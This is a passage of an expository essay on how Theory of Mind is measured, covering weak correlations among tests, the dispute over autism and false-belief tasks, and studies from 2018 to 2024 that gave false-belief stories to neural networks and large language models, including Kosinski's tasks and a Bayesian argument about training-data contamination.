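Their account must also explain why children recover. In the Göttingen studies, children answered the standard true-belief question reliably again only at around ten, much later than Fabricius's estimate. If the question first confuses children because they wonder why anyone would ask it, they should recover when they better understand how people use questions, or when they can reason about what the experimenter thinks they think. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy tested this in 2022 with three groups of children aged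 six to ten. In the first group, children who were better at reasoning about thoughts about thoughts did better on the true-belief question. The researchers found no such link in the other two groups, and skill at understanding indirect language did not predict success in any group.

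## 2012 to today: tests that do not agree with one another

Fabricius and Rakoczy disagree about what children are doing in one kind of task. Researchers can also learn what a test measures by checking whether people who do well on it tend to do well on other Theory of Mind tests. By 2012 they had many tests to compare, including harder ones written for older children and adults. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, counted 75 tests in studies of how adults differ from one another. Scores on these tests often correlate surprisingly weakly.

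### How to tell whether tests agree

Two tests can agree just because they use the same method. If both consist of long stories, good readers will do well on both, whatever the stories are about. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore wanted researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and set out all the correlations in a table. The invented numbers below show what a psychologist might hope to find after testing Theory of Mind and memory, each once with written stories and once with short films. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, roughly the correlation each test would have with a near-copy of itself.

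| | Theory of Mind, stories | Memory, stories | Theory of Mind, films | Memory, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Mind, stories | (0.85) | | | |
| Memory, stories | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Theory of Mind, films | 0.55 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Memory, films | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.85) |

The two Theory of Mind tests correlate 0.55, which is evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske also asked for discriminant validity, evidence that a test differs from tests of other things. So 0.55 should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method (0.10 and 0.15) and those between tests of different traits that share a method (0.30 and 0.25). (They also required the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three traits.) If 0.55 and 0.30 were swapped, the story test of Theory of Mind would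 correlate more strongly with a memory test than with the other Theory of Mind test, and it would be reasonable to suspect that the story test mostly measured how well people cope with stories.

Few researchers had published such tables, and those that Campbell and Fiske found mostly looked bad. Their classic example of a failure involves an ability close to Theory of Mind. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared parts of a social intelligence test with parts of a test of "mental alertness". One part of the social test asked people to recognise mental states. Scores on it correlated 0.47 with vocabulary, which was part of the mental alertness test, but only 0.23 with memory for names and faces and 0.31 with sense of humour, two other parts of the social test.

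### Preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults several Theory of Mind tests. These included false-belief tasks, the interpretation of indirect language and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge feelings from photographs. The correlations between tests were minimal at every age. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, reported that four- and six-year-olds' combined score on several false-belief tasks was not significantly related to whether they understood that people can hide their emotions. Wellman and Liu had placed these two abilities next to each other on their scale.

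Scores varied widely on every test, so the correlations were not low simply because everyone had done well. But Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, notes that there were too few children for a factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of abilities behind many scores. A moderate correlation can also easily fail to reach significance in a small sample. The factor analysis of the adults' scores found no clear structure.

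### Do the tests require Theory of Mind?

Low correlations would be unsurprising if many of the tests did not require Theory of Mind. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require it. As Navarro summarises their criteria, a test must require people to represent someone else's mental state when it differs from their own. It must also be impossible to pass by simpler processes, such as following someone's gaze or recognising an expression.

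The standard false-belief task meets the first criterion, unlike a true-belief story. But it fails the second if Fabricius is right that children can pass it without considering what Sally believes.

The Eyes test is a more important case because it appears in 149 of the 273 studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed, while the next most popular test appears in 33. In the current version, which Baron-Cohen and others published in 2001, people look at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four words, such as "terrified" or "annoyed", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Someone could do this by knowing what annoyed eyes look like, without considering what the person is annoyed about or believes, so it is a doubtful test of Theory of Mind by either criterion. Navarro took the same criteria into account when she chose tests for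 her own study, but she still included the Eyes test.

Yeung and colleagues sorted the evidence on the Eyes test by type. The table gives the number of studies with each result.

| What the studies checked | Good | Mixed or middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the items agree with one another? | 22 | 16 | 7 |
| Do people score about the same on a retest? | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Do scores correlate with other social measures? | 27 | 7 | 11 |
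| Do groups that should differ, such as autistic and non-autistic people, differ? | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Do scores go with social functioning in everyday life? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best evidence for the test is that groups score differently on it, but the difference could come from something else the test requires. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, cite a study in which vocabulary and grammar accounted for nearly half the variation in scores. In another, skill at reading difficult words aloud best predicted scores. It is also unclear what makes an answer right. The creators of one children's version admitted that nobody knew what the children in the photographs had been feeling.

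In 1997, Baron-Cohen and colleagues wrote that the test's correlation with Happé's Strange Stories, in which people explain why characters lie, joke or bluff, "warrants direct testing". They gave participants both tests, but Gernsbacher and Yergeau could not find the correlation in either of the works that should have reported it, so they averaged the results of 27 later samples and got a correlation of 0.09.

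### Theory of Mind and general intelligence

Navarro's study comes closer to what Campbell and Fiske had asked for, because it included tests of other abilities. She gave nine tests to 203 American adults recruited online. Three tests measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and three measured crystallised intelligence, acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. The other three were Theory of Mind tests, which she chose to be as different as possible. One was the Eyes test. In another, people read short stories and picked out remarks that might have upset someone.

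The third was the director task. Participants see a set of shelves holding objects, and a figure called the director stands behind the shelves and asks for one of the objects, such as "the small cup". A few compartments have closed backs, so the director may not be able to see the smallest cup. Participants should choose the smallest cup that he can see.

| | Eyes test | Short stories | Director task |
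|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes test | – | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Short stories | 0.24 | – | 0.18 |
| Director task | 0.17 | 0.18 | – |
| Raven's matrices (fluid) | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Number series (fluid) | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Letter series (fluid) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| General knowledge (crystallised) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Synonyms (crystallised) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Antonyms (crystallised) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

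All three Theory of Mind tests correlated most strongly with Raven's matrices, in which people choose the figure that completes an abstract pattern. The Eyes test correlated more strongly with each of the six intelligence tests than with either of the other Theory of Mind tests. Thorndike's questions about mental states had failed in much the same way.

Navarro then compared statistical models of these results. A model with three separate abilities gave impossible correlations above 1 until she also counted the Eyes test as a measure of fluid intelligence. Even then, it fitted barely better than a model that treated all the Theory of Mind tests as tests of fluid intelligence, and neither fitted well. She concluded that Theory of Mind has several parts and that it is distinct from general intelligence, but her data support the first conclusion better than the second.

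### What poor measurement can explain

A low correlation does not by itself show that two tests measure different abilities. Every score includes some luck, such as a good guess or a misread question, and luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from this kind of random error. Random error lowers correlations by a predictable amount:

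observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second test)

In Navarro's study, the Eyes test and the short stories each had a reliability of 0.72, so they would have correlated at only 0.72 even if they had measured exactly the same ability. They correlated at 0.24, and dividing this by 0.72 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.33. The same correction gives 0.25 for the Eyes test and the director task, whose reliability was 0.66, and 0.54 for the Eyes test and Raven's matrices, whose reliability was 0.81. The Theory of Mind tests therefore have more in common than the raw correlations indicate, but the Eyes test still correlates more strongly with Raven's abstract puzzles than with the short stories or the director task.

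Unreliability also cannot explain why the Eyes test and the Strange Stories correlate at only 0.09 on average. Even if both tests had a reliability of 0.5, which would be very poor, the true correlation would be 0.18.

Scores near the ceiling are a separate problem, because a test on which nearly all adults do very well can't measure much of the difference in ability between them. Yeung and colleagues found average scores for 59 of the 75 adult tests. On 29 of these, including the Strange Stories, adults averaged more than 85% on at least part of the test. This is partly because psychologists designed 43 of the 75 tests to detect differences between groups, and a test can do that well even if almost everyone in one of the groups finds it easy.

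For 30 of the tests, no study in the review reported anything about reliability. Of the 93 correlations reported between tests, 63 were above 0.19. That is a low threshold, since two tests correlated at 0.19 share less than 4% of their variation. Yeung and colleagues also counted the highest figure whenever a study gave several, which could increase the number above the threshold. The tests are usually related, but only weakly, and often nobody knows how much of the weakness comes from poor measurement.

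The evidence from children is better. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, report that when children take a set of false-belief tasks, a single underlying factor explains their scores, and that they score similarly when retested. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement among tasks is closer to reliability than to validity, because the tasks use nearly the same method. But Apperly and colleagues also cite Devine's meta-analysis of 76 studies that followed children over time, using various tests. Children's earlier and later scores correlated at about 0.40, which is similar to the stability of general intelligence in early childhood. The tests therefore probably measure something in common, although some of it may be language or general ability.

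### The claim that autistic people lack a Theory of Mind

If these tests do not measure one ability, it is unclear what autistic people who do badly on them are supposed to lack. Gernsbacher and Yergeau reviewed the research that followed the 1985 Sally-Anne study and concluded that it fails in many ways to support the claim that autistic people lack a Theory of Mind.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau first dispute that the difficulty is specific to autism. Children who are blind or deaf, or who have language impairments, cerebral palsy or epilepsy, are also prone to fail false-belief tasks. Baron-Cohen acknowledged in 2009 that lacking a Theory of Mind "may not be specific" to autistic people. Gernsbacher and Yergeau think the common factor is often language. In two studies they cite, vocabulary predicted false-belief scores better than a diagnosis of autism did. Language probably explains a good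 deal, but it does not easily explain why, in Leslie and Thaiss's study and others, autistic children failed the false-belief task with Sally and passed a similar task about a photograph.

They also found that some famous results did not replicate. In 1986 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith asked children to arrange pictures into stories. In one story, a girl turns to smell a flower, a boy takes her teddy bear from behind her, and she finds it gone. On stories like this, autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than typically developing children, a very large difference. When four other teams repeated the experiment, the average difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

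The difference on the Strange Stories shrank too, from 1.70 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.23 in more than a dozen replications. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count this as a failure because the 99.9% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.48, includes zero. But most psychologists use a 95% interval, which would run from about 0.08 to 0.38 for the same data. The replications therefore suggest a small difference on this test.

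Finally, if the tests measure something people need in social life, scores should predict how well people get on with others. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list dozens of studies in which scores did not significantly predict empathy, everyday social skills or relations with peers. In one, Baron-Cohen and others divided 395 autistic adults by how well they did on a Theory of Mind test. The groups differed only in language, not in empathy or in the severity of their autism.

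This list is less damaging than it looks, because a non-significant result does not rule out a modest relationship, especially when the test is unreliable. Apperly and colleagues cite several studies in which older children and adolescents with higher scores did have better social skills, even after allowing for language and self-control. Gernsbacher and Yergeau would have a stronger case here if they had averaged the results, as they did for the replications.

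Gernsbacher and Yergeau also cite more direct evidence that many autistic people understand others well. In one study, researchers secretly filmed autistic adults with another person, then asked the autistic adults what the other person had been thinking and feeling. They did no worse than non-autistic adults. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also describe an "arms race" in which researchers responded to autistic people's success on one test by writing a harder one. If a failure counts as evidence that autistic people lack the ability and a pass only shows that the test was too easy, no result could count against the claim. They also consider the claim harmful because it encourages people to dismiss what autistic people say about their own minds.

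The blog post *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* replies that the low correlations do not make the tests invalid, since each may measure a different aspect of autistic people's difficulties. This is a fair answer to one part of the argument and fits Navarro's results, but it means abandoning the idea of a single missing ability. Each supposed difficulty would then need its own evidence, and success on the Sally-Anne task would be weak evidence about the others.

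### Several abilities, clearer names or a new account

Psychologists have not settled on a response. Dowker and Frye (2025) note in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* that psychologists still debate whether Theory of Mind is a single entity. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* recommends dividing it into components, matching tests to each component, and then looking for the mental processes behind people's scores.

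Researchers risk announcing a new component whenever two tests fail to correlate. Campbell and Fiske's matrix offers some protection, because a component would need at least two quite different tests that agreed with each other better than with tests of anything else. Navarro could not provide this evidence because she used only one test for each component she had in mind.

Quesque and Rossetti complain that the field's vocabulary is as imprecise as its tests. Clearer names would at least be easy to adopt. If the Eyes test measures how well people recognise expressions, researchers can call it a test of expression recognition and keep the results, though they would have to give up some of the conclusions they drew from them.

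*What are they all doing in that restaurant?* (2024) points out that someone could pass every task and still have no idea what their spouse is thinking. The paper favours an interview of 35 to 40 questions about how people understand their own and others' minds. The interview covers more of ordinary life, but it suits only people who can talk at length about such things, so it could not replace the Sally-Anne task for young children.

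Apperly and colleagues think the deeper problem is that psychologists have no theory of what it means to be good at understanding people. Nearly everyone grasps false belief in childhood, so having the concept cannot explain why some adults understand people better than others. Even Maxi's story has more than one possible answer. Everyone gives the same one because the story is written to suggest it, but Maxi might know that his mother likes to keep chocolate in the other cupboard.

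Apperly and colleagues give an example from ordinary life, in which a secretary chooses a birthday present for his boss on behalf of the office. He is sure she would most enjoy a wine tasting, but he buys opera tickets because she might not want her colleagues to dwell on how much she likes alcohol. He has to think of several things she might want and then judge which fits the occasion. On their account, a good mindreader attributes to someone thoughts and feelings that other people, including that person, would accept as plausible and appropriate. People learn to do this through years of dealing with one another.

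One prediction is that the number of different situations in which a child can apply the idea of false belief will be a better guide to her later social ability than how far she has progressed on a scale like Wellman and Liu's. One objection to the account is that agreement is the wrong standard, because everyone in an office can be wrong about what the boss wants.

Critics raised similar questions in a 2025 exchange over a study by Wendt and others. They disputed how the study had classified its tests and asked how anyone can score mindreading when nothing establishes the right answer. They also asked how much a high score depends on experience with the kinds of people in the test.

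A study by Lee and others, described by Apperly and colleagues, offers a partial answer. Young adults from varied backgrounds helped write stories based on their own lives, and each author decided the correct answers. The test therefore comes closer to measuring accuracy about a particular person than agreement with a group. When 2,612 adolescents and adults took it, a single factor explained their scores on the nine items, though all nine used the same method. People did better on stories by authors who resembled them, including in autistic traits, and the best mindreaders depended least on this resemblance.

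If that is right, autistic people may score lower on a test written by non-autistic people partly because they think differently from the people who wrote it. Non-autistic people often find autistic people hard to understand too, and the sociologist Damian Milton calls this mutual misunderstanding the "double empathy problem". Apperly and colleagues suggest a stronger test of the idea, using stories and questions that autistic people have helped to write.

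## 2018 to 2024: language models take the tests

If a test written by non-autistic people can measure something different in autistic people, it may measure something different again in a computer program. Researchers gave versions of the false-belief task to small neural networks in the late 2010s, and then to large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Developers have long since replaced the systems tested in those years, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do. The arguments about how to interpret them continue.

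### Sally and Anne on a grid

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what simple artificial agents would do next, based on observations of their behaviour. The agents moved around small grid mazes. Each had a favourite object but had to visit another square, the subgoal, before collecting it. An agent could see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet's input covered the whole maze.

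Whenever an agent reached the subgoal, the other objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly swapping places, sometimes within the agent's view and sometimes outside it. For the Sally-Anne test, the researchers made an agent see its favourite object and then walk away to the subgoal. The agent became much less likely to turn back if the objects swapped within its view, but went back as before if they swapped outside it. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted this difference, even for agents it had not been trained on.

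*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a replication with a similar network. The replicators attributed the network's success mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs. Such patterns are unlikely to explain ToMnet's original result, because ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training included no swaps.

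But ToMnet could still have used a rule about behaviour of the kind Bennett described. In a maze where nothing ever swaps, an agent's next step depends on what it can see now and what it has already passed. A network that learns this will predict, without any notion of belief, that a change out of sight won't affect the agent's next step. Whether the network uses such a rule or a notion of belief matters less to Rabinowitz and colleagues, who judge an understanding of others by how much it helps with prediction and planning. They concluded that Theory of Mind "can arise simply by observing competent agents".

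### Stories that a rule could answer

The first large sets of written false-belief questions for machines came from computer templates. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) used three types of generated story about Sally, Anne and some milk, with four questions about each. In the first, Sally watches Anne move the milk from the fridge to the pantry. In the second, Sally leaves the room before Anne moves the milk. The third continues the second. Anne leaves and Sally comes back, so Sally sees where the milk is, but Anne does not know she has seen it. The table gives the right answers and the length of each example story.

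| Question | True belief (4 sentences) | False belief (5 sentences) | False belief about a belief (7 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for it? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally searches? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 10,000 examples. The best network of each kind answered every question correctly when each story contained a single episode, but scored between 82% and 94% when stories contained several, below the researchers' standard of 95%. Adding occasional irrelevant sentences lowered the scores further, to between 77% and 89%.

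One of the networks did better on the last question in the table than on the one before it, although people find the last question harder. The researchers suspected that the pattern of answers was the reason. The two false-belief stories look alike, and the last question has the same answer in both, while the question about where Sally will look has a different answer in each. When the researchers changed the data so that the question about Sally also had the same answer in both stories, which made one of the answers wrong, the network learned it almost perfectly. It seems to have been learning which answer goes with which kind of story, whether or not the answer was true.

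In 2019 Le and others argued that such formulaic stories make a flawed test, especially for a system that has trained on them. On the examples in the table, a program can get everything right by counting sentences, without keeping track of who saw what. It can answer the third question with "fridge" if the story has five sentences and "pantry" otherwise, and the fourth with "pantry" if the story has four sentences and "fridge" otherwise. Le and others built a new set of stories, called ToMi, with distracting sentences in random places and events in varying order. Nematzadeh and colleagues had already warned that good performance on toy tasks like theirs "is not sufficient for reasoning capabilities".

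Their networks also failed for reasons that had little to do with beliefs. One kept every sentence of a long story in memory and was right only 5% of the time about where Sally would look in a false-belief story. When the researchers limited its memory to two episodes, it was right 97.5% of the time. Old episodes were a task demand for this network, much as remembering a long story is for a three-year-old.

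### GPT-3 does little better than chance

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave the ToMi questions, each with two possible answers, to GPT-3, a large language model released by OpenAI in 2020. GPT-3 got 90–100% of the questions about facts right, but at best 60% of the 1,342 questions about what someone in the story thought or would do. Giving it more than four solved examples beforehand made little difference. With four examples, it tended to name the object's latest location regardless of what the character had seen. Three-year-olds make the same error, but Sap and colleagues attributed GPT-3's error to a known tendency of language models to favour whatever came last in the text.

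GPT-3 also scored 55% on three-option questions about everyday social situations, more than 30 percentage points below people. It often mixed up the people in a situation. In one question, Aubrey babysat Tracey's children to earn some money, and GPT-3 predicted that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do.

Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones. Sap and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was probably not the best way to give them social understanding, and suggested training them through interaction with people. Four months later, newer versions of GPT-3 seemed to have solved the problem.

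### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, argued that developers don't need to build Theory of Mind into a model. People constantly write about characters with different desires and beliefs. A model that could track those beliefs would better predict the next word, so training on text might produce the ability as a by-product.

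The classic false-belief stories were probably in GPT-3's training data, so Kosinski had research assistants write 40 new ones without telling them his hypothesis. Half followed the Smarties task and half the Sally-Anne task. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The model completed three separate sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and two that depended on what she believes is in it. It then completed the same sentences for a version with the popcorn and chocolate swapped, and a task counted as solved only if all six completions were right.

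The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks, and the November 2022 version solved 93%. To check whether the newer model was relying only on how often each word appeared, Kosinski shuffled the words of two stories 10,000 times each. The model gave the right set of answers for about 3% of the shuffled versions of one story and 11% of the other, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

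However, every scored story in the preprint involved a false belief, so a model could pass by always predicting that the character is wrong. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski revised the stories and added three true-belief controls to each. The table shows the four versions of a story about John, Mark and a cat, with the predictions of two simple rules.

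| What happens | Where John will look | "He is always wrong" | "He looks where he last saw it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat from basket to box while John is away | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| John watches Mark move the cat to the box | Box | Basket | Box |
| Mark moves the cat while John is away, then phones to tell him | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Mark takes the cat out while John is away, then puts it back | Basket | Box | Basket |

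The first rule fails all three controls, and the second fails the one in which Mark phones. The phone call is a good addition because John gets his belief from something other than sight. Fabricius's rule would fail too, as it does in other true-belief stories.

Each task now had eight stories, the four versions and their reversals, with two prompts per story. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task. A model picking between two containers at random would do so about once in 65,000 attempts, compared with once in 64 in the preprint.

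| Model | Preprint, February 2023 | Published study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70%, like seven-year-olds | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93%, like nine-year-olds | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | Not yet released | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) | Not yet released | 75%, like six-year-olds |

### What the stricter scoring changed

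Over nine months, Kosinski revised his tasks, and davinci-003's performance fell from the level of a nine-year-old to below that of a three-year-old, although the model had not changed. He reports that it solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after he revised the stories, and 20% after he added the controls. ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, which he took as a sign that its success was robust.

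Davinci-003's score fell from 60% to 20% with the controls, but this drop is not enough to show that the model had been relying on a trick, because the controls also raised the number of prompts per task from four to 16. If davinci-003 had the same chance of answering each prompt correctly, and its mistakes were independent of one another, then solving 60% of tasks with four prompts would mean solving 0.6⁴, or about 13%, with 16, even if the controls were no harder than the original stories. Its mistakes probably came in clusters, which would make the expected drop smaller. The controls may well have exposed a weakness, but we would need separate scores for the true-belief stories to show it.

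The comparison with children is also misleading, because researchers usually score a child on one belief question at a time. If mistakes are independent, as assumed above, a model that solves 20% of the tasks answers about 90% of the prompts correctly, and one that solves 75% answers about 98%. By that measure, Kosinski's strict scoring understates how well both models perform.

The ages Kosinski assigned to models depend heavily on which children he used for comparison. In his February preprint, five-year-olds averaged only 43%. The March version compared davinci-002's 70% with six-year-olds instead of seven-year-olds. The published study used the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues and matched ChatGPT-4's 75% to six-year-olds. By the meta-analysis's formula, however, children reach 75% at about four years and eight months. Saying that a model performs "like a six-year-old" therefore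 adds little to its score except the suggestion that it understands other people as well as a six-year-old does.

Kosinski argued that a single ability explained models' performance on tasks modelled on the Smarties and Sally-Anne tasks, because their scores on the two kinds correlated at 0.98. This correlation is weak evidence, because the 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would rise together across such a range. ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the Smarties-type tasks but only 60% of the Sally-Anne-type tasks, whereas Wellman and colleagues had found that children do equally well on both. The model may have reached its answers differently from children, or the written Sally-Anne stories may have been harder to follow.

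The study's most persuasive evidence may be how ChatGPT-4's completions changed as a story unfolded. Kosinski added one sentence at a time and asked for a completion after each. When the story had mentioned only a bag filled with popcorn, the model nearly always had Sam tell a friend that she had found popcorn. Its completions shifted to chocolate as Kosinski added the misleading "chocolate" label and then the fact that Sam did not look inside. The model always had Sam see popcorn when she opened the bag, and it sometimes added, unprompted, that the contents surprised her. It was less consistent on one control, in which Sam had looked inside before reading the label but the model still had her report chocolate in 11.5% of completions.

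### From passing to having

In 2023 Bubeck and others at Microsoft also wrote that GPT-4 has "a very advanced level of theory of mind". They based this on a few examples, which can show that a model can give impressive answers but not how often it does. Tomer Ullman showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that davinci-003 failed slightly changed versions of two of Kosinski's stories. Kosinski criticized Ullman for also relying on a few examples.

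In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), Van Duijn and others compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on more advanced tasks, including understanding indirect language. The GPT models that had received extra training in following instructions often did better than the children. Models trained only to predict text mostly failed. Van Duijn and others suggested that the extra training rewards a model for taking into account what the other person wants. The training may also have taught the models to answer test questions in the expected form.

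*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with adults on reasoning about nested mental states, up to the sixth order. A sixth-order statement contains six nested mental states: Ann thinks that Bob hopes that Carol knows, and so on. GPT-4 performed at the adult level overall and outperformed the adults on sixth-order questions. People probably find these questions hard mainly because they lose track of who thinks what about whom. If so, the result shows that GPT-4 was better at following nested sentences, not that it understood people better.

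Results also varied with the choice of tests. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and others found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false-belief tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

The researchers' claims became more careful. In their 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues examined how far models "have developed" higher-order Theory of Mind. In the version published in 2025, they asked how far models can "perform tasks which require" it. The later wording is better, although part of the dispute is whether a model needs Theory of Mind to do the tasks. Kosinski dropped the claim about emergence from his title and eventually left readers to decide whether models have the ability.

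Kosinski offers an argument for taking seriously the possibility that language models have Theory of Mind. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who does not know Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, and concluded that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing. Kosinski asks us to imagine a working copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny operator following instructions replaces each neuron. He thinks we should credit the whole brain with understanding and Theory of Mind, though no operator has either. He argues that since a single neuron has no Theory of Mind and the full copy does, the ability must appear somewhere in between, and a language model might already be past that point.

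If we accept his view of the copied brain, this is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model cannot have Theory of Mind because it consists of simple parts following rules. But the argument gives no reason to think the ability appears when a network starts passing false-belief tasks.

### Kosinski's dilemma

In the preprint, Kosinski allowed that GPT-3 might have solved the tasks by using language patterns that nobody had noticed. But if a machine can pass the tests without Theory of Mind, he asked, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" In his view, either the models have the ability or psychologists have to re-examine decades of research on people.

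The dilemma assumes that a pass must mean the same thing whoever achieves it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why it need not:

odds of ability after a pass = odds before × P(pass with the ability) ÷ P(pass without it)

Odds are the probability that someone has the ability divided by the probability that they do not, so a 50% probability is odds of 1. The strength of the evidence from a pass is the pass rate among those with the ability divided by the pass rate among those without it. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass does not change the odds.

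The pass rate among those without the ability can differ greatly between children and models. Young children who fail mostly make a systematic error, so few of them would pass by accident. They are also unlikely to have heard the story before, whereas a language model's training data almost certainly includes it. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in Communications of the ACM that scientific articles have cited the two papers behind Kosinski's tasks more than 11,000 times, and that at least seven English Wikipedia articles discuss the experiments. GPT-3's training data included all of Wikipedia. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in training data, can raise a model's score without giving it any new ability.

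The numbers below are made up for illustration. In each case, we start by assuming that the test-taker is equally likely to have or lack the ability.

| | Four-year-old, one story | Model, one familiar story | Model, new stories with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(pass with the ability) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| P(pass without it) | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Ratio | 9 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Probability of ability after a pass | 90% | 55% | 83% |

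Passing the same story is good evidence that a child has theory of mind but almost no evidence that a model does. Similarly, an exam result is uninformative about a pupil who has already seen the paper, but the exam is still useful for pupils who haven't. We can therefore reject the inference from passing the test to having theory of mind for models and still accept it for people.

Testing a model on additional familiar stories would add little evidence. If a model without the ability passes one story because it has learned the pattern, it will probably pass the next for the same reason. The likelihood ratio for the second pass is then close to 1, so 40 such passes are not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

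The starting odds also matter. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has Theory of Mind should move to about 6% after the familiar story and 21% after the new stories with controls. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 55% and 83%. Two people can therefore agree about how good a test is and still disagree about whether the model has Theory of Mind. There is less room for this disagreement about a four-year-old, because nearly all children eventually come to understand false belief.

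Kosinski's question still has some merit. The figure of 0.10 for children is a guess, and it is much too low if Fabricius is right about how many of them pass. When researchers discover that a model passes by some shortcut, they should ask whether children could use it too. They need to check each shortcut separately, because a child who has not read thousands of articles cannot pass by remembering them.

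### The case for crediting the models

In his later study, Kosinski tries to move from the middle column of the table to the last one. His assistants wrote the original stories in August 2021, and he reports that the models' training data ended before September of that year. The controls required different answers to nearly identical stories, so a model that had memorised the ending of a similar story would still have to adapt it to what John had seen or heard. The figure of 0.15 in the last column is only a guess, but it should be well below the figure for one famous story.

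Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied that new characters and objects are not enough if the pattern of the story is familiar. Because newer models had improved suddenly, they suspected that developers might have trained or engineered the models to solve such tasks, though they offered no direct evidence. They also noted that people with a Theory of Mind write the training texts and give the feedback that shapes a model's answers, so a model might pass by recognising patterns in those texts and that feedback. They did not rule out a genuine Theory of Mind, but they wanted tests with radically different patterns and several kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion.

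Children also learn from people who have a Theory of Mind, and Kosinski cites evidence that family conversation and familiarity with words for mental states are associated with better performance. He claims that exposure to stories about people with different beliefs may have produced the ability in models, which is roughly what many psychologists think happens in childhood. Learning from examples is a way of acquiring an ability, so it does not by itself show that a model lacks one.

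Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue more generally that the common dismissal of models as "just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or part of one) needs further justification. The phrase describes what developers train a model to do, but not what the model had to learn to do it well.

Kosinski also asks readers to interpret failures as carefully as successes. If davinci-003 gets a story about a transparent container wrong, the reason may be that it doesn't understand transparency, just as a child may fail the Sally-Anne task because she misunderstands the question. Psychologists who make this allowance for three-year-olds should at least consider it for models.

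Critics accused of a double standard can reply that they apply the same formula to children and models, and get different results because the two have had different experience. That reply works as long as they can say how a system without the ability would pass the test. Memorising a famous story is a specific explanation, and researchers can test it by changing the story. It is much less clear what pattern would let a model pass all eight versions of an unfamiliar story. A critic who assumes after every pass that some such pattern must exist has joined the kind of "arms race" that Gernsbacher and Yergeau objected to in research on autism.

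## 2023 to 2026: altered stories and what failure shows

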